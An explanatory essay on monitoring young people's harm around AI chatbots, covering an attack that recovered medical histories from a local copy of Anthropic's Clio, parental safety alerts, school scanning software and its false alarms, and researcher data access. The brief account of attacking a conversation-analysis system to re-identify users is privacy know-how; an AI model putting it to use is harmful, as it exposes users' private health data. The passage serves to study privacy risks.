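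Even the more private version may leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections.

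The company had also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack summaries it planned to publish. The specialists couldn't identify any users in two weeks, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Anthropic considers an attack like the one on the local copy extremely difficult in practice, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which period a study will cover. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers running a study, or people they know, might know the period. The audit is good evidence about the summaries the specialists examined but weaker evidence that nobody could successfully attack a future study.

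*Urania* (2025) describes a system with *differential privacy*, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Suppose one conversation could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.1. Ten conversations could then change it by at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If a summary mentioning jokes about Maya was almost impossible without those ten conversations, it would still be almost impossible with them. A guarantee this strong would protect the pupils' privacy but also hide the pile-on.

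### What happens after someone copies the picture

A chatbot's provider can see a pupil's request for a cartoon of Maya, but not what happens once the pupil posts the cartoon in another company's group chat. The provider's logs may record a download, but probably not a screenshot.

Many messaging apps, including WhatsApp, use *end-to-end encryption*. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipients' devices have the keys to unscramble it. The messaging company delivers the message but can't read it, so the two companies couldn't reconstruct the pile-on even if they combined their records. The chatbot's provider might not be able to tell whether the pupil deleted the cartoon or 180 people saw it.

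An invisible watermark identifying the cartoon as machine-made wouldn't solve this, because somebody would have to open the picture to check for it. Software on every phone could check before encrypting each message, but it would have to inspect everyone's private pictures to find a few harmful ones.

### Alerts to parents

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending safety alerts to parents who have linked their ChatGPT accounts with their teenagers' accounts. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. OpenAI says a small trained team reviews these cases and contacts the parent if it sees acute distress. The company accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025).

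These alerts mostly concern danger to the person using the chatbot. They could still help Maya if she told ChatGPT that the jokes made her want to hurt herself, but by then the pile-on would have done much of its damage. In July 2026, OpenAI also began alerting parents when it bans their teenager's account for violent activity, according to the updated version of its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). This alert concerns danger to others, but it goes to the parents of the teenager who may cause the harm. It isn't intended to cover general anger or fiction, and a cartoon about a dropped lunch tray would be unlikely to count as violence.

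When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders didn't know how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrived or how often the system missed an emergency. They warned that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

Tests that autumn supported this concern. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from a group at the children's advocacy organisation Common Sense Media, reports that no parent account received an alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process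 for linking accounts. Two alerts for 450 prompts would be a poor measure of the failure rate, because not every prompt necessarily justified contacting a parent, but the lack of alerts on the newly linked accounts is more worrying.

More alerts wouldn't help every teenager. One whose parent is violent or unsympathetic may be safer if the chatbot doesn't contact home. Other teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know it could contact home, and may not find anyone better to tell.

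### Software that scans school accounts

Many American schools pay companies such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write and store in their school accounts. Software flags possible signs of violence, self-harm, bullying or sexual content, and company staff review the flagged material and alert the school. The scans cover messages between pupils, which a chatbot's provider can't see, but not what pupils send from personal accounts on their own phones, such as the pictures the Louisiana boys shared on Snapchat.

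False alarms are hard to avoid because serious abuse makes up a small share of messages. In an invented example, pupils send 100,000 messages, of which 20 are abusive. A detector that catches 90% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 18 abusive messages and about 1,000 that are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 18 | 2 | 20 |
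| Other messages | About 1,000 | About 98,980 | 99,980 |

The share of alarms that are correct is:

18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

Staff would have to read about 57 flagged messages to find each abusive one. Catching every abusive message would add only two correct alarms. Reducing the share of harmless messages flagged from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, but would still leave about 100 false alarms alongside the 18 correct ones. Even if human reviewers kept all 18 correct alarms and dismissed 95% of the original 1,000 false ones, nearly three-quarters of the alarms reaching the school would be false.

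Real schools have reported somewhat better results. In August 2025, Sharon Lurie of the Associated Press reported that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them as non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. Some of the remaining 400 or so alerts may have helped pupils in serious trouble. The figures don't include emergencies that the software missed.

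Besides wasting a teacher's time, a false alarm can do a student much greater harm. Lurie also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The school's monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

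There was some reason for the detector to flag a sentence about killing people, but an adult who read the earlier messages and talked to the girls could have learned what she meant. She still owed an apology to anyone her joke had hurt, but jailing her overnight was a terrible response.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to the same investigation. Some of those hospitalisations may have saved a life, but a lawyer who works on such cases told Lurie that many children remember the experience as traumatic. The total doesn't show how many pupils would have been better off with a counsellor.

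Storing the alerts also creates a risk of disclosure. During an earlier investigation, the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* asked a school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, and the district mistakenly gave them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Some pupils had written about depression, suicidal thoughts and problems at home. Pupils whose only computer is on loan from their school have the hardest time avoiding this kind of monitoring.

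### Opening the data to researchers

Outside researchers can check a company's conclusions and ask questions that its staff wouldn't. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups study Claude through Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received categories and percentages, but never the conversations.

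A group at Stanford found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This suggests that third parties often have a stake in what a chatbot produces. The study doesn't show whether anyone was harmed, because the researchers had no information about what users did next and no way to contact the people affected.

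The method can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Researchers can't check the original conversations, so a badly worded question is hard to detect. Anthropic removed one question from an Oxford group's results because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

Each study drew a new random sample, which helps protect users but prevents researchers from following a group over time. A sample might include one of the ten jokes about Maya and miss the other nine. To study harm in a setting, researchers would need to combine such data with surveys of the people there.

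Anthropic paid for the analysis and found the project slow and expensive. The researchers could publish unwelcome findings, but the company chose the groups and had the final say over which data the researchers received. Other companies may refuse to share data, as X did when researchers requested data about Grok. A legal right of access would let independent researchers rely less on a company's goodwill, though regulators would still have to enforce it.

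### Reports from people in the chat

Members of a group chat can already read its messages, so one of them can report a problem without anyone else monitoring the whole chat. This can work even when the messages are encrypted. When someone reports a WhatsApp chat, for instance, their app sends the company a few recent messages that the app has already decrypted.

A member could report all ten jokes about Maya, even if the pupils had made them with ten different chatbots. The report could include the laughing replies and explain why the jokes hurt, which none of the chatbot companies could know. But someone has to be willing to report the jokes, and other pupils may punish them for snitching. Reports can also be false or malicious, and a group of friends might report Maya together.

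The response to a report affects whether people make further reports. Owens and colleagues talked to 66 young people, aged 12 to 21, about what they need from professionals when they face harm outside the family. The young people wanted adults to tell them what information was being shared, with whom and when. They also wanted help that made a difference and a say in decisions. One said, "You're still going to be vulnerable if you have somebody making all decisions."

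These young people had not used a service built around contextual safeguarding, so they couldn't say how well one would work. But a school could easily follow their advice. Before a pupil reports something, the school could explain who will read the report and when it would have to tell someone else. It could also let the pupil choose which adult to talk to, and tell them the result afterwards.

### When monitoring is defensible

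Neither critics nor supporters of monitoring have agreed on a complete set of conditions for AI. The conditions in the table are inferred from Wroe and Lloyd's criteria and from the reasons schools and companies give for their systems.

| Condition | What a critic could accept | What a supporter could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meeting young people's needs, with no reuse of the data for general policing | Preventing serious harm, with a written list of the dangers to look for |
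| Consent | Informed consent, with a real chance to refuse | Clear notice to everyone, and action without consent only in an emergency |
| Retention | Deleting data as soon as it has served its purpose | Keeping data long enough to identify a pattern, with a fixed deadline for deletion |
| Who may act | A trusted adult responsible for the young person's welfare | A trained reviewer first, with police involved only for a credible threat |
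| A say for those watched | A share in deciding whether and how to monitor | A way to see, correct and challenge what adults conclude |

The deepest disagreement is about consent. If a school lets pupils opt out, the pupil making fake nudes may be the first to do so, and protecting his privacy would harm the girls in the pictures. If nobody can opt out, hundreds of pupils lose some privacy because of what a few might do. A school can reasonably act without that boy's permission once a girl reports him, but reading everyone's messages in case someone is making fake nudes is much harder to justify.

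The two sides should still be able to agree on much. Neither has reason to defend a secret map of pupils' friendships, or a detector that contacts the police before an adult has read the conversation. A school could begin with anonymous surveys and a trusted way to report harm. If it also scanned school accounts, it could search only for a few immediate dangers and quickly delete the false alarms.

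Before renewing the software, the school could publish how many alerts were false, how many led to useful help and how many led to punishment. It could then ask the pupils, including those wrongly flagged, whether the scanning made them safer, and switch it off if the benefits didn't justify the harm.
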